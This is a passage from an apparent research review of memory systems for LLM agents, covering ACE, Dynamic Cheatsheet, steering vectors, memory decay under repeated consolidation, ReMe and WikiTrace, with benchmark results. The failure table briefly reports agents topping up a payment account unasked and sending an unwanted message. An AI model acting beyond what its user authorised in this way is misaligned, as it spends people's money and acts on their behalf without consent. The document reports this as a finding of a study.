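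Full records also became less useful as they grew longer. Their benefit fell from 18.4 points for runs of five to ten actions to 2.9 points for runs of more than 35, while the note's benefit fell from 21.9 to 13.2. The tasks matched to longer records were harder, so length may not be the only cause.

The results of the first three conditions agree with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a full record helps more than a general summary. The fourth shows that a short text can outperform the record if its writer knows the new task. Some of that advantage may come from planning rather than memory, because a model examined the task before the agent began. A planner without memory also helped in the MIA experiments. The setup also favoured reuse, because Li and colleagues built the new tasks from the stored runs and the harness selected a usable record for 94.8% of those tasks.

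### Rules and episodes in RPMS

Yuan, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *RPMS*, separated the effects of written rules and stored experience. People wrote the rules, which include procedures for each type of task and facts about the environment. One ALFWorld rule is that heating an object takes a single command and leaves the object in the agent's hand. The experience, which they call episodic memory, consists of 233 short entries from practice on other tasks. Of these, 157 are lessons from failed actions, 64 are successful sequences and 12 describe actions whose conditions and effects the agent had confirmed.

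They tested every combination of the two. The ALFWorld agent used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and the ScienceWorld agent used GPT-4. ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments and awards up to 100 points per task.

| In the prompt | ALFWorld, all 134 games | "Look" games (18) | "Place" games (24) | ScienceWorld score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35.8% | 55.6% | 33.3% | 44.9 |
| Experience | 41.0% | 11.1% | 70.8% | 46.0 |
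| Rules | 50.7% | 33.3% | 75.0% | 51.3 |
| Both | 59.7% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 54.0 |

Experience alone raised the ALFWorld average by seven games, which could be chance. But the agent solved nine more "Place" games, which involve putting an object somewhere, and eight fewer "Look" games. If the added text helped merely by being present, it would be unlikely to affect two kinds of task so differently.

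Rules alone added 20 games. The rules are short texts, much like lessons, so this gain shows that even a small model can act on such text when it states precisely which actions are possible.

Combining rules and experience worked only with safeguards. The system tracks the agent's location and what it is holding, and skips entries recorded when the agent's hand was full if it is now empty, or the reverse. It also removes entries that contradict a rule and marks possible conflicts. Without this conflict handling, the agent solved 47.8% of the games, slightly fewer than with rules alone. Even with it, adding experience to the rules lowered the success rate from 61.9% to 47.6% on tasks that involve cooling an object.

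The full system also cut the average number of steps from 37.3 to 30.9, but successful runs took about 14 steps in every condition. The reduction came from failed runs, many of which ended early with a wrong action instead of continuing to the 50-step limit.

### Steering the model's activations

Two further methods use past runs without putting lessons in the agent's prompt. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, change the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. Their method works in four steps:

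1. It pairs a successful and a failed run of the same task. It can also divide a single failed run into useful steps and bad ones, such as repeated commands or actions that produced errors.
2. It passes both sides of each pair through the model and stores the resulting activations.
3. For a new task, it retrieves the pairs from similar old tasks and calculates the main direction in which their good and bad activations differ.
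4. It adds this direction, called a steering vector, to the activations of a chosen layer for every token the model writes.

The last step is a simple addition:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha\, v(q)$$

Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is the layer's activation at token *t*, *v*(*q*) is the steering vector for task *q*, and α sets the vector's strength. The model's weights stay the same, and the vector takes up no space in the context window.

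The team tested three small models on ALFWorld, WebShop, ScienceWorld and BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks. The table shows average scores.

| Memory | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| General lessons as text | 28.5 | 29.9 | 31.8 |
| Steering vector | 28.9 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| Workflows as text | 32.7 | 34.2 | 37.9 |
| Steering vector and workflows | 34.5 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

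Steering worked slightly to clearly better than general lessons, but plain-text workflows worked better still. This weakens the argument that text is a poor medium for procedures, although combining steering with workflows gave the best results. The steering vector also has to suit the task. An earlier method that adds the same vector on every task lowered the average score of all three models.

Steering can also change the steps an agent takes. In one ALFWorld game about heating an object, the agent needed 33 steps without steering and 14 with a steering vector computed from paired runs.

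The method requires access to the model's internal activations, which rules out models available only through a company's API. It also applies one constant vector for the whole run, even if the agent should search first and stop searching later. And people can correct a wrong lesson much more easily when it is written as a sentence than when it is stored as a list of numbers.

### Training lessons into the weights

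*Procedural Memory Distillation* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) uses lessons to train the model and then discards them. The model attempts each training problem several times, and a program checks the answers. The memory stores these attempts, lessons about individual problems, and patterns that recur across similar problems.

The same model then acts as student and teacher. The student sees only the problem. The teacher also sees the stored lessons and feedback on the current attempts, so it can often predict better what should come next. Training moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's at each token of the student's own attempt:

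$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<s}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, m, g, y_{<s})\big)\right]$$

KL measures how far the student's predictions π are from the teacher's predictions *q*. Both depend on the problem *x* and the attempt so far, *y*<sub>&lt;*s*</sub>, but only the teacher's predictions also depend on the memory *m* and the feedback *g*. The updated student makes new attempts, which update the memory. After training, the model works without any memory.

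The following results are for Qwen3-8B on SciKnowEval, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. SDPO is the same kind of training without lasting memory.

| Condition | SciKnowEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.9 | 27.1 |
| Growing memory, no training | 54.0 | 35.9 |
| Training with a fixed memory | 65.0 | 47.5 |
| SDPO | 74.4 | 47.9 |
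| Training with a memory discarded after each update | 75.7 | 48.1 |
| Full method | 77.2 | 51.7 |

Most of the improvement over the original model comes from training, since SDPO alone accounts for 26.5 of the 29.3 points on SciKnowEval. Lasting memory mattered more for programming, where it added 3.6 points over a memory that Liu and colleagues discarded after each update. A fixed memory was worse than none on the science questions, probably because its lessons no longer matched the mistakes the model made as it improved.

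The method has not yet been shown to work on agent tasks. Liu and colleagues tested it on problems with a single answer and left long tasks with tools and changing environments to future work. It also requires a reliable automatic check and access to the model's weights. If a wrong lesson enters the weights, deleting it from the store does not remove it from the model.

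## Playbooks rewritten after every task: ACE and the decay experiments

Lessons are easier to correct as text than in a model's weights. In most systems, however, a language model makes the corrections, and its edits can damage a good memory. The risk is greatest for a playbook, a single document of lessons that the harness puts in the prompt for every task and updates after most of them. A system called ACE (agentic context engineering) reduces the damage by changing individual entries instead of rewriting the whole document. ACE improved agents' results considerably in its developers' tests, but in later experiments ACE and several other memories became less useful as updates accumulated.

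### Dynamic Cheatsheet

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, maintain a playbook with two alternating model calls. One call answers a question with the playbook in its prompt. The other, the curator, reads the answer and writes a new version of the entire playbook:

$$M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

Here *M<sub>i</sub>* is the current playbook, *x<sub>i</sub>* the question and *ỹ<sub>i</sub>* the model's answer. The curator is not given the correct answer, so it has to decide on its own what belongs in the playbook. In a second version, the curator also gets the three most similar earlier questions with their answers, and it updates the playbook before the model answers instead of afterward.

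The benefit depended on whether the model found something worth storing. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles with a plain prompt, 19% with detailed instructions and an empty playbook, and 99% with the second version's playbook. Early in the series, it wrote a short program that tries every combination, and it reused the program from then on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and improved only from 12% to 14%. Smaller models gained little because they produced few correct solutions to store.

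### How a rewrite can erase a playbook

A long collection of details may not survive a rewrite as easily as one short program does. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, followed a Dynamic Cheatsheet through a series of tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. At step 60, the playbook had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the curator cut the playbook to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without a playbook.

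The team calls this context collapse. This single case does not show how often such collapses happen. The team also describes a slower loss, brevity bias, in which repeated revision favours short, general instructions. In earlier work on generating software tests, for example, prompts kept converging on advice such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which omits everything specific to the software.

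### How ACE updates its playbook

ACE divides the playbook into small entries. Each has an identifier, a text and two counters, which track how often the agent found the entry helpful or harmful. An invented playbook for the laboratory agent might include these:

| Entry | Helpful | Harmful | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay-03 | 6 | 0 | After a timeout during payment, check the order history before trying again. |
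| search-11 | 4 | 1 | If a part number gives no hits, search by maker and size. |
| ship-02 | 1 | 5 | The glassware supplier delivers free of charge. |

In the main experiments, the same model performs three roles, and ordinary software makes the actual changes:

1. The generator attempts the task with the playbook in its prompt and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. The reflector examines the run and its outcome, and extracts lessons from what worked and what failed. It can refine them over several rounds.
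3. The curator turns these lessons into a few new entries.
4. A program adds the entries to the playbook and updates the counters. It also compares the entries' embeddings to find and remove duplicates, either after each update or when the playbook becomes too long.

An update can still add a wrong entry, but no model call can replace the whole document with a summary. Developers can build the playbook in advance by going through a set of training tasks up to five times, or let it grow while the agent works.

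### ACE's results

The table shows ACE's results on AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.1. The average also includes the share of scenarios in which the agent solved every variant of a task.

| Playbook | Normal tasks | Harder tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 41.5% | 42.4% |
| ACE, built in advance with correct solutions | 76.2% | 57.3% | 59.4% |
| ACE, built in advance without them | 75.0% | 54.4% | 57.2% |
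| Dynamic Cheatsheet, built during the test | 65.5% | 52.3% | 51.9% |
| ACE, built during the test | 67.9% | 61.4% | 56.1% |
| ACE, built in advance and continued during the test | 69.6% | 66.0% | 59.5% |

ACE's published 7.6-point lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet comes from the last row, where ACE had a head start from training tasks. Without it, the lead is 4.2 points.

Itemised updates explain much of ACE's improvement. On the normal tasks and scenarios, ACE averaged 70.3% with them and 56.9% without them, compared with 53.3% for the agent without a playbook.

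In a separate cost test, the agent made only slightly fewer model calls per task with ACE (about 14.7) than without it (15.2), and it read more than twice as many input tokens with ACE. Because the playbook stays largely the same between calls, the model provider could reuse earlier computation for 92% of the input, which reduced the input cost by 83%.

ACE depends on good feedback. AppWorld provides some automatically, because faulty code produces an error message. FiNER, which tests whether a model can label terms in financial documents, has no such signal. When ACE built its playbook during that test without the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. With the correct answers, it rose to 76.7%.

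Occasional bad lessons did much less harm. Zhang, Hu and colleagues made the reflector produce harmful advice while ACE built a playbook for FiNER. Accuracy was 76.1% when they did this at every fifth update, compared with 78.3% when they never did. It fell below the accuracy without a playbook only when they did this at every update.

### Memory and dreaming in Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic's Managed Agents, a commercial service for running agents, includes editable memory. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a store of ordinary files, which the agent reads and edits with the same command-line tools it uses for other work. Several agents can share a store, and some can have read-only access. A log records which agent and session made each change, and developers can restore an earlier version.

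The announcement cites results from two customers. The retailer Rakuten says its agents make 97% fewer errors on the first attempt, at 27% lower cost, and the document-processing company Wisedocs says it verifies documents 30% faster. The announcement does not describe how they measured these results or what they compared the agents with.

As agents add notes session by session, a store accumulates duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a process called dreaming to clean it up, announced in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). According to the documentation, Anthropic's *Dreams*, it works as follows:

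1. A developer selects a memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions. The developer can also give instructions, such as to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes.
2. A model reads the store and the session transcripts. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries, and adds patterns it finds across the sessions.
3. The service saves the result as a new store and leaves the old one unchanged.
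4. The developer can attach the new store to future sessions or delete it.

A dream typically takes from a few minutes to a few hours. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, says its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold in its own tests. The size of that improvement is hard to judge without the starting rate. Dreaming was still a research preview in November 2026.

Unlike an ACE update, a dream reorganises the whole store, so it could lose details as Dynamic Cheatsheet did. But it runs between sessions instead of after every task, and the model can consult the original transcripts. The old store also remains available if a person reviewing the new one finds something missing.

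### Anthropic's experiments on what to save

Reorganising notes later matters because an agent has to decide what to save before it knows its next task. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) starts from this problem. A Korean summary of the research, PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), divides memory into four parts: the original session records, selected notes, a wiki of linked topic pages, and a short text the agent receives at the start of each session.

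Anthropic's tests included database queries, legal writing, searches of company documents and the video game Pokémon Red. The effect of memory varied with the model and its instructions. Some saved notes hindered later work because they contained unverified guesses or outdated information. An agent may treat a guess in its notes as an established fact, whereas the original record would show how the guess arose.

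On one set of 25 questions about company documents, Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with a wiki and a search tool, compared with 53% with search alone. This is only modest evidence for the wiki because there were so few questions. The wiki had no clear benefit on another task, where a single document usually contained the answer. Building and maintaining the wiki also took extra computation.

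### One update compared with many

If a model revises its notes often enough, they can become faulty even when the evidence behind them is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied consolidation, in which a model rewrites several experiences or lessons into fewer, more general ones. They published the paper in May 2026 and later added experiments. They tested ACE, Dynamic Cheatsheet, Agent Workflow Memory and CLIN, which stores statements about cause and effect.

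On ALFWorld's household tasks, the team had models write memories from the same correct run records. In one-pass consolidation, the model used the whole collection at once. In streamed consolidation, it received the records in batches and revised its memory after each batch. Agents with streamed memories scored 17 to 38 points lower. Writing a separate memory for each type of task worked better than combining all types, and streamed memories declined faster when batches contained mixed tasks.

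Streaming sometimes raised scores before lowering them. On ScienceWorld, the simulated science experiments, the model received four run records at a time. Scores rose until about step 20, then declined through step 100, in some cases below the level without memory. On WebShop, the simulated store, Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.64 with eight examples but 0.20 with 128, the same as with no memory.

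A good starting memory did not prevent the decline. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a memory for ALFWorld, then had the much smaller GPT-5-nano keep updating it from the same records. All three models that used the memory did worse as the updates continued. Part of the decline may be due to GPT-5-nano's weaker writing, but the records had not changed.

### Solved puzzles that the agent later failed

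The best-known result comes from ARC-style grid puzzles, similar to those in Continual-ARC. Each puzzle has a hidden rule, such as recolouring the largest objects, and the agent writes its solution as a Python function. The team chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, then had it consolidate lessons from those same puzzles one at a time while it could see the correct solutions. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19, compared with 18 when its memory came from one-pass consolidation.

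The revised paper's abstract gives GPT-5.4's failure rate on the puzzles as 54%, but the main text gives it as 46%. The data support the main text. The agent solved 10 of 19 puzzles, a failure rate of 47%, and its failure rate averaged 44% over ten repetitions of the experiment. The abstract seems to report the share of puzzles the agent still solved as the share it failed.

Chance probably accounts for part of the drop from 100%. In a larger follow-up, Zhang, Lin and colleagues used the 33 puzzles that the agent had solved at least half the time over ten runs without memory. It averaged 58.5% on these. If it had solved all 19 original puzzles every time, the average would have been at least 79%. The agent therefore probably solved some of the 19 by luck and would have failed some of them on a rerun without memory.

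The follow-up gives a better estimate of the damage because it compares averages over repeated runs:

| Memory | Average success | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of consolidation | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one round, the average had fallen by less than the usual variation between runs, but the agent could no longer solve 11 of the puzzles. After ten rounds, the average had fallen by 20 points. Over ten repetitions on the original 19 puzzles, the agent averaged 70.0% with memories written in a batch and 55.8% with streamed memories. Repeated updating therefore lowered the average there by about 14 points, less than one would expect from the first run.

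### Run records without lessons

To test whether consolidation helped, the team also gave agents the run records alone. On ALFWorld, AppWorld and WebShop, these were summaries of individual runs that no model had merged or turned into general lessons. The table shows success rates for six of the combinations they tested.

| Test and model | No memory | Run records | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
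|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 90% | 79% | 65% | 58% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 52% | 81% | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 92% | 73% | 81% | 81% |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52% | 59% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 73% | 65% | 68% | 68% |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 66% | 74% | 68% | 64% |

Run records had a large advantage on ALFWorld, as in the ExpeL and Memp experiments. The differences were smaller on AppWorld, where ACE gave Haiku its best result. It also gave Qwen its best result, 76%, when ACE received the correct answers while building its playbook.

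On the ARC-style puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 76.6% over ten runs with records of correct code and 38.6% without memory. Its results did not decline as records accumulated. Prompt length is also unlikely to explain the damage from consolidation, because accuracy changed by less than four points when the team padded the prompt with up to about 790,000 tokens of other puzzles.

### Three causes of faulty lessons

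Zhang, Lin and colleagues trace the decline to three mistakes in how models generalise. First, a model may combine experiences that do not belong together. When GPT-5.4 had to consolidate eight new puzzles at every step, it often merged puzzles with different rules into one lesson. It could tell the types apart when it was free to keep the original records, but its store covered all six types only after 71 steps and 568 examples.

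A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it holds. In ALFWorld, lessons from one type of task increasingly interfered with similar tasks, such as placing an object and cleaning an object before placing it. In a series of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, a memory that combined everything learned so far finished 203 points behind memories written separately for each task. A model that reviewed the entries found about five times as many overgeneral lessons in the combined memory as in the separate ones. One WebShop memory contained a workflow that encouraged the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying the product, and removing that workflow raised the success rate.

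The opposite mistake occurs when all the examples are alike. After repeated updates from one family of puzzles, the agent could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations. The lessons described features of those examples instead of the rule they shared.

### Which updates do the damage

Another experiment limited what the model could see or change at each update. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 updates, each using one puzzle.

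| Rule for updating the memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model can rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| The model sees earlier lessons but can only add new ones | 50.0% |
| The model sees earlier lessons and can add or delete | 64.0% |
| The model cannot see earlier lessons and can only add new ones | 70.0% |
| The harness stores the run records without lessons | 76.6% |

These figures do not clearly support the team's claim that rewriting is the most damaging step. Forbidding rewrites recovered only 6.8 of the 33.4 points that separate the first and last rows, about as much as accuracy typically varied between runs. Hiding the earlier lessons recovered another 20 points, which suggests that new lessons inherited mistakes from old ones.

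But hiding them is not a practical solution. With eight puzzles per update, it lowered accuracy slightly in most comparisons, and the model kept writing lessons it already had. The memory grew to almost five times as many entries and eventually outgrew the context window.

ACE avoids full rewrites, but its new entries can still build on mistaken ones. In tests of seven memory systems over 400 steps, ACE lost more than any other on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, finishing 50 points below its peak. With Claude Sonnet 5, it finished 10 points below. These drops somewhat overstate the decline, because the peak is the highest of several noisy measurements, and later scores would often be lower even if the memory had not become worse.

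The team also let four stronger models manage their own memories in OpenCode, a harness for coding agents. On the ARC-style puzzles, GLM 5.2 improved from 22% to 44%, then fell back to 22%. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished at 18%, compared with 28% without memory, and GPT-5.5 at 68%, compared with 78%. Sonnet 5 also declined from its peak but stayed eight points above its level without memory, so the decline does not always erase the entire benefit.

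### ReMe: deleting lessons that do not help

If old mistakes contaminate new lessons, removing them early should help. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Remember Me, Refine Me*, built a memory system, ReMe, that tracks what happens when an agent uses each lesson. It counts how often the harness has retrieved the lesson, *f*, and how many of those tasks ended in success, *u*. The system deletes the lesson when both of these conditions hold:

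$$f \ge \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{u}{f} \le \beta$$

The minimum α prevents ReMe from deleting a new lesson before it has been retrieved enough times to judge, and β sets the lowest acceptable success rate. With hypothetical settings of α = 5 and β = 0.5, ReMe would delete a lesson that the harness had retrieved ten times with only four successes.

That could be a mistake if the ten tasks were hard and the agent would have solved only two of them without the lesson. A useless lesson could also survive on easy tasks, because the rule uses a fixed threshold instead of a comparison with the same agent without memory. The rule also needs reliable outcomes. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, deleting records based on a model's judgement lowered accuracy on network attacks.

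ReMe also limits which lessons it adds. It builds its first lessons by comparing successes and failures across eight attempts at each training task. After that, it normally adds lessons only from successful runs, because a single failure often gives too little information about its cause. When a run fails, the agent can reflect and retry up to three times, and ReMe keeps the resulting lesson only if a retry succeeds.

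The table compares the agent without memory, with a fixed set of lessons, and with lessons that ReMe keeps adding and deleting. BFCL-V3 tests whether a model uses software tools correctly.

| Model | BFCL-V3: none, fixed, updated | AppWorld: none, fixed, updated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.3%, 44.5%, 45.2% | 15.0%, 17.1%, 24.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.7%, 51.9%, 55.0% | 22.6%, 25.4%, 34.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.6%, 56.1%, 56.2% | 27.2%, 31.5%, 42.0% |

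Continued updates added 8 to 11 points on AppWorld but much less on BFCL-V3. These figures combine new lessons, retries and deletion, so they do not show how much deletion contributed. Cao and colleagues also say that the 8-billion-parameter model with ReMe outperforms the 14-billion-parameter model without memory. It does on AppWorld but not on BFCL-V3, and the larger model's average over the two is slightly higher.

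Deletion also seemed to help in the ARC-style experiment, where a model that could delete lessons did better than one that could only add them.

### Fewer updates and more original records

Another option is to let the agent decide when to consolidate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave agents separate stores for run records and lessons, and let them keep records, delete them or consolidate them into lessons. The agents quickly filled the space for records and wrote few lessons. The records also provided most of the benefit. When agents had only the lessons, their accuracy fell to the level of agents without memory. Agents that could keep and delete records but not write lessons did at least as well as those that could also write lessons.

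The abstract says agents with this choice were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate, but ten repeated runs in the revised paper do not show such a lead. After 400 steps with one puzzle per update, agents that could choose averaged 49.0% and agents forced to consolidate 43.2%. Forced consolidation was ahead with eight puzzles per update, 47.8% to 39.8%, and slightly ahead with 32, 59.0% to 55.4%.

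Waiting for more evidence seems to help more than giving the agent a choice. Both methods worked best with 32 puzzles per update, perhaps because a larger batch makes it easier to see which puzzles share a rule. Dreaming also examines many sessions together, but these experiments did not test it.

Changing the agent's instructions can limit the harm from a memory that has already decayed. An automatic prompt optimiser raised accuracy with one such memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, recovering much of the loss. The prompt it selected made the agent rely less on its memory by telling it to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with the current examples.

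Keeping every run record is not a lasting solution either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the collection would grow without limit and that agents cannot easily combine useful parts of different runs. A selection of records may be enough when tasks are similar. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 92% of the time with 64 records, 90% with all of them and 77% with 16. For more varied work, agents will still need general lessons, preferably linked to the run records that support them.

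## Lessons linked to the runs they came from: WikiTrace

WikiTrace, a memory system that Lee and colleagues presented in November 2026, gives an agent short lessons and links to the records of the runs they came from. The agent can open a record to check a lesson before following it. With these links, the agent solved more new tasks than with the lessons alone, and it failed fewer tasks that it could already solve. The agent's instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the links may not account for the whole improvement.

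### One label for a whole run

WikiTrace addresses a problem in every memory built from labelled runs. Labelling a whole run a success or a failure does not show which action mattered, so the lesson writer has to guess. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that even people may need expert knowledge to find the decisive step in a failed run.

Lee and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld, the household game. Some of its tasks require the agent to examine an object under a desk lamp while holding it. In one training run, the agent switched on a lamp with a pencil lying next to it. The game ended only several turns later, when the agent picked up the pencil. ExpeL wrote a rule from a batch of successful runs that included this one. According to the rule, the task is complete when the lamp is on and the object is next to it, "either on the surface or in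 your hand".

A later task was to look at a vase under the desk lamp. The agent switched on the lamp beside the vase, left the vase on the desk and declared the task done, which counted as a failure. It had solved the same task in all three runs without memory. The pencil run was correctly labeled a success, and the last few turns of its record contradict the rule. But ExpeL gives the agent only the rule, so the agent could not check it against the record.

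### The causes of 355 failures

To find out how often this happens, Lee and colleagues collected 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three runs without memory. The runs come from ExpeL, ReasoningBank, Agent Workflow Memory, WikiTrace and a version of WikiTrace without links. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, compared each failed run with a successful one and located the first turn where they diverged in a way that led to the failure. It could attribute the failure to memory only if the agent's reasoning referred to a stored item, or if the agent followed an item's steps where the run without memory did something else.

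| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 (20%) | The lamp rule |
| A sound lesson did not cover the task | 41 (12%) | A friend asked for an online order and a payment request. A lesson about answering requests by text led the agent to send an unwanted message as well. |
| The agent misused a sound lesson | 45 (13%) | A lesson stated that the items in an order can be changed only once. The agent concluded that the address could be changed repeatedly. |
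| The agent passed over a better lesson | 28 (8%) | The agent searched the contacts as one lesson advised but ignored another about reading every page of results, and missed one of six friends. |
| No link to memory | 171 (48%) | The agent topped up a payment account without being asked. |

Following a stored item therefore accounts for 184 of the failures, or 52%. Wrong rules caused 31 of ExpeL's 101 failures but only two of the 68 with Agent Workflow Memory, which stores steps from successful runs. Its workflows more often failed because the agent used them on the wrong task or misapplied them.

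The 52% figure is rough because the judge relied mostly on the agent's stated reasoning. An agent may cite a lesson and fail for another reason, or follow one without mentioning it.

Failures in other studies had a different mix of causes. For *MemDev-Bench*, people inspected 115 failures on coding tasks and found that the most common mistake was applying an old solution to the wrong component or stage, often after the agent had found the right files. Some agents also made larger changes than the task needed, or kept following memory when test results contradicted it. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes another failure, in which lessons about checking one's work make an agent overconfident, so it runs superficial checks and misses part of the specification.

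Xu and colleagues found that harm was much rarer in 8,000 software repairs attempted with memory. The agent used memory harmfully in only 16 runs, five of which still succeeded. Memory could do little damage because the agent mostly ignored it. Most of the stored items that reached the agent were irrelevant, and the agent left more than half of the relevant ones unused.

### Lesson, explanation and run record

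WikiTrace stores three linked documents for each training run:

- *Lessons.* Each one describes what to do and when it applies, and names its source run and that run's outcome.
- *An explanation of the run.* It lists the decisions that seem to have caused the success or failure, each with a supporting observation.
- *The run record.* It contains the agent's reasoning, actions and observations, unchanged.

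A model reads one run and its label at a time, then writes the explanation and up to three lessons. The system never merges, edits or deletes a lesson. This avoids the decay that repeated rewriting can cause. It also ties every lesson to a single run, whereas ExpeL's lamp rule came from several. But duplicates and contradictions remain in the store, and the agent has to sort them out.

At the start of a task, the harness puts all the lessons in the prompt, 141 of them in one ALFWorld example, along with a list of the three most similar past runs. The explanations and records are in read-only files that the agent can search with ordinary command-line tools. Its instructions are to open a lesson's source in four situations:

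- The lesson leaves out exactly how to do something.
- The lesson comes from a failed run.
- Two lessons disagree.
- An action has failed.

The instructions also forbid the agent to replay an old run, because the new task starts from a different situation. The agent may take from the old run only facts it can check against the current task, such as the format of a command. CAVE-Mem, by comparison, checks whether a lesson suits the current question but does not return to the run it came from.

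In one case from PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that a lesson from a successful run recommended. The agent with WikiTrace opened the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. The agent with only the lessons followed the wrong lesson and failed.

A simpler design would put the full run records in the prompt. In *MemDev-Bench*, this reduced the number of steps by about 34% compared with no memory. But on the harder tasks, the agent read 16 to 33 million input tokens per task, compared with about 6 million with the memory systems. Adding unrelated runs also raised the rate of harm from 0.7% to 4.2% on tasks the agent normally solved, though that test had only 50 tasks. With links, an agent can read only the part of a record it needs.

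### Results on eight test suites

Lee and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight suites from five benchmarks. Every memory came from the same training runs with correct labels and stayed fixed during the test. The table shows average scores over three trials.

| Suite | No memory | Lessons alone | WikiTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 94.4 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 94.3 | 97.3 | 98.8 |
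| ScienceWorld | 83.7 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| PlanCraft, familiar items | 72.3 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| PlanCraft, new items | 56.3 | 73.0 | 81.3 |
| τ³-bench, retail customer service | 86.8 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| AppWorld, normal | 75.4 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
| AppWorld, new apps | 72.7 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| Average | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |

The lessons alone account for 7.5 points of WikiTrace's 10.7-point improvement over no memory. Access to the sources and the instructions for using them together add the other 3.2 points. About half of that comes from the two PlanCraft suites, where scores varied widely between trials. On the other six suites, WikiTrace scored an average of 2.1 points higher than the lessons alone. With a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the difference was 1.8 points across three suites.

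ExpeL, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank averaged between 80.3 and 81.7. The test protocol put ExpeL at a disadvantage because ExpeL could not compare failed attempts with successful ones or add old run records to the prompt, as it normally does.

### Lost tasks and the rerun baseline

WikiTrace had a higher Gain and a lower Regression than the other memories. Across the suites, the agent without memory usually failed 172 tasks and usually solved 649. The table shows how many tasks in each group had a different outcome in an average trial.

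| Memory | Failures repaired, of 172 | Successes lost, of 649 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 61 | 53 |
| ReasoningBank | 66 | 53 |
| ExpeL | 62 | 64 |
| Lessons alone | 98 | 39 |
| WikiTrace | 113 | 26 |

Regression averaged 4.5% across the suites with WikiTrace and 6.5% with the lessons alone. When Lee and colleagues ran the agent three more times without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before.

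Given the rerun figure, a lost task is weak evidence against a memory. The three older systems had Regression rates close to or above the rerun's, so they did much less net damage than the number of lost tasks would suggest.

Even if a memory's rate equals the rerun's, some of its lessons may cause failures while others prevent failures that would have happened by chance. WikiTrace's rate is less than half the rerun's, which suggests that it prevented more failures than it caused. Subtracting the 9.7% from the 355 diagnosed failures would also be wrong, because those failures came from tasks the agent had solved all three times. The rerun figure also covers tasks it had solved only twice, which it is more likely to fail by chance.

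Chance changes of this size are common. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks (11.5%) passed in one of two equivalent runs and failed in the other, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely word. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. One agent fixed 34.4% of the bugs in an average run. Given five attempts, it would fix 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% every time.

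### When agents looked at the sources

In the three text-based games, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and PlanCraft, the agent opened a source in 430 of about 1,600 runs. It did so in 44% of runs on tasks it had never solved without memory and in 22% of runs on tasks it had always solved. Language-model judges classified why the agent opened the source and what changed.

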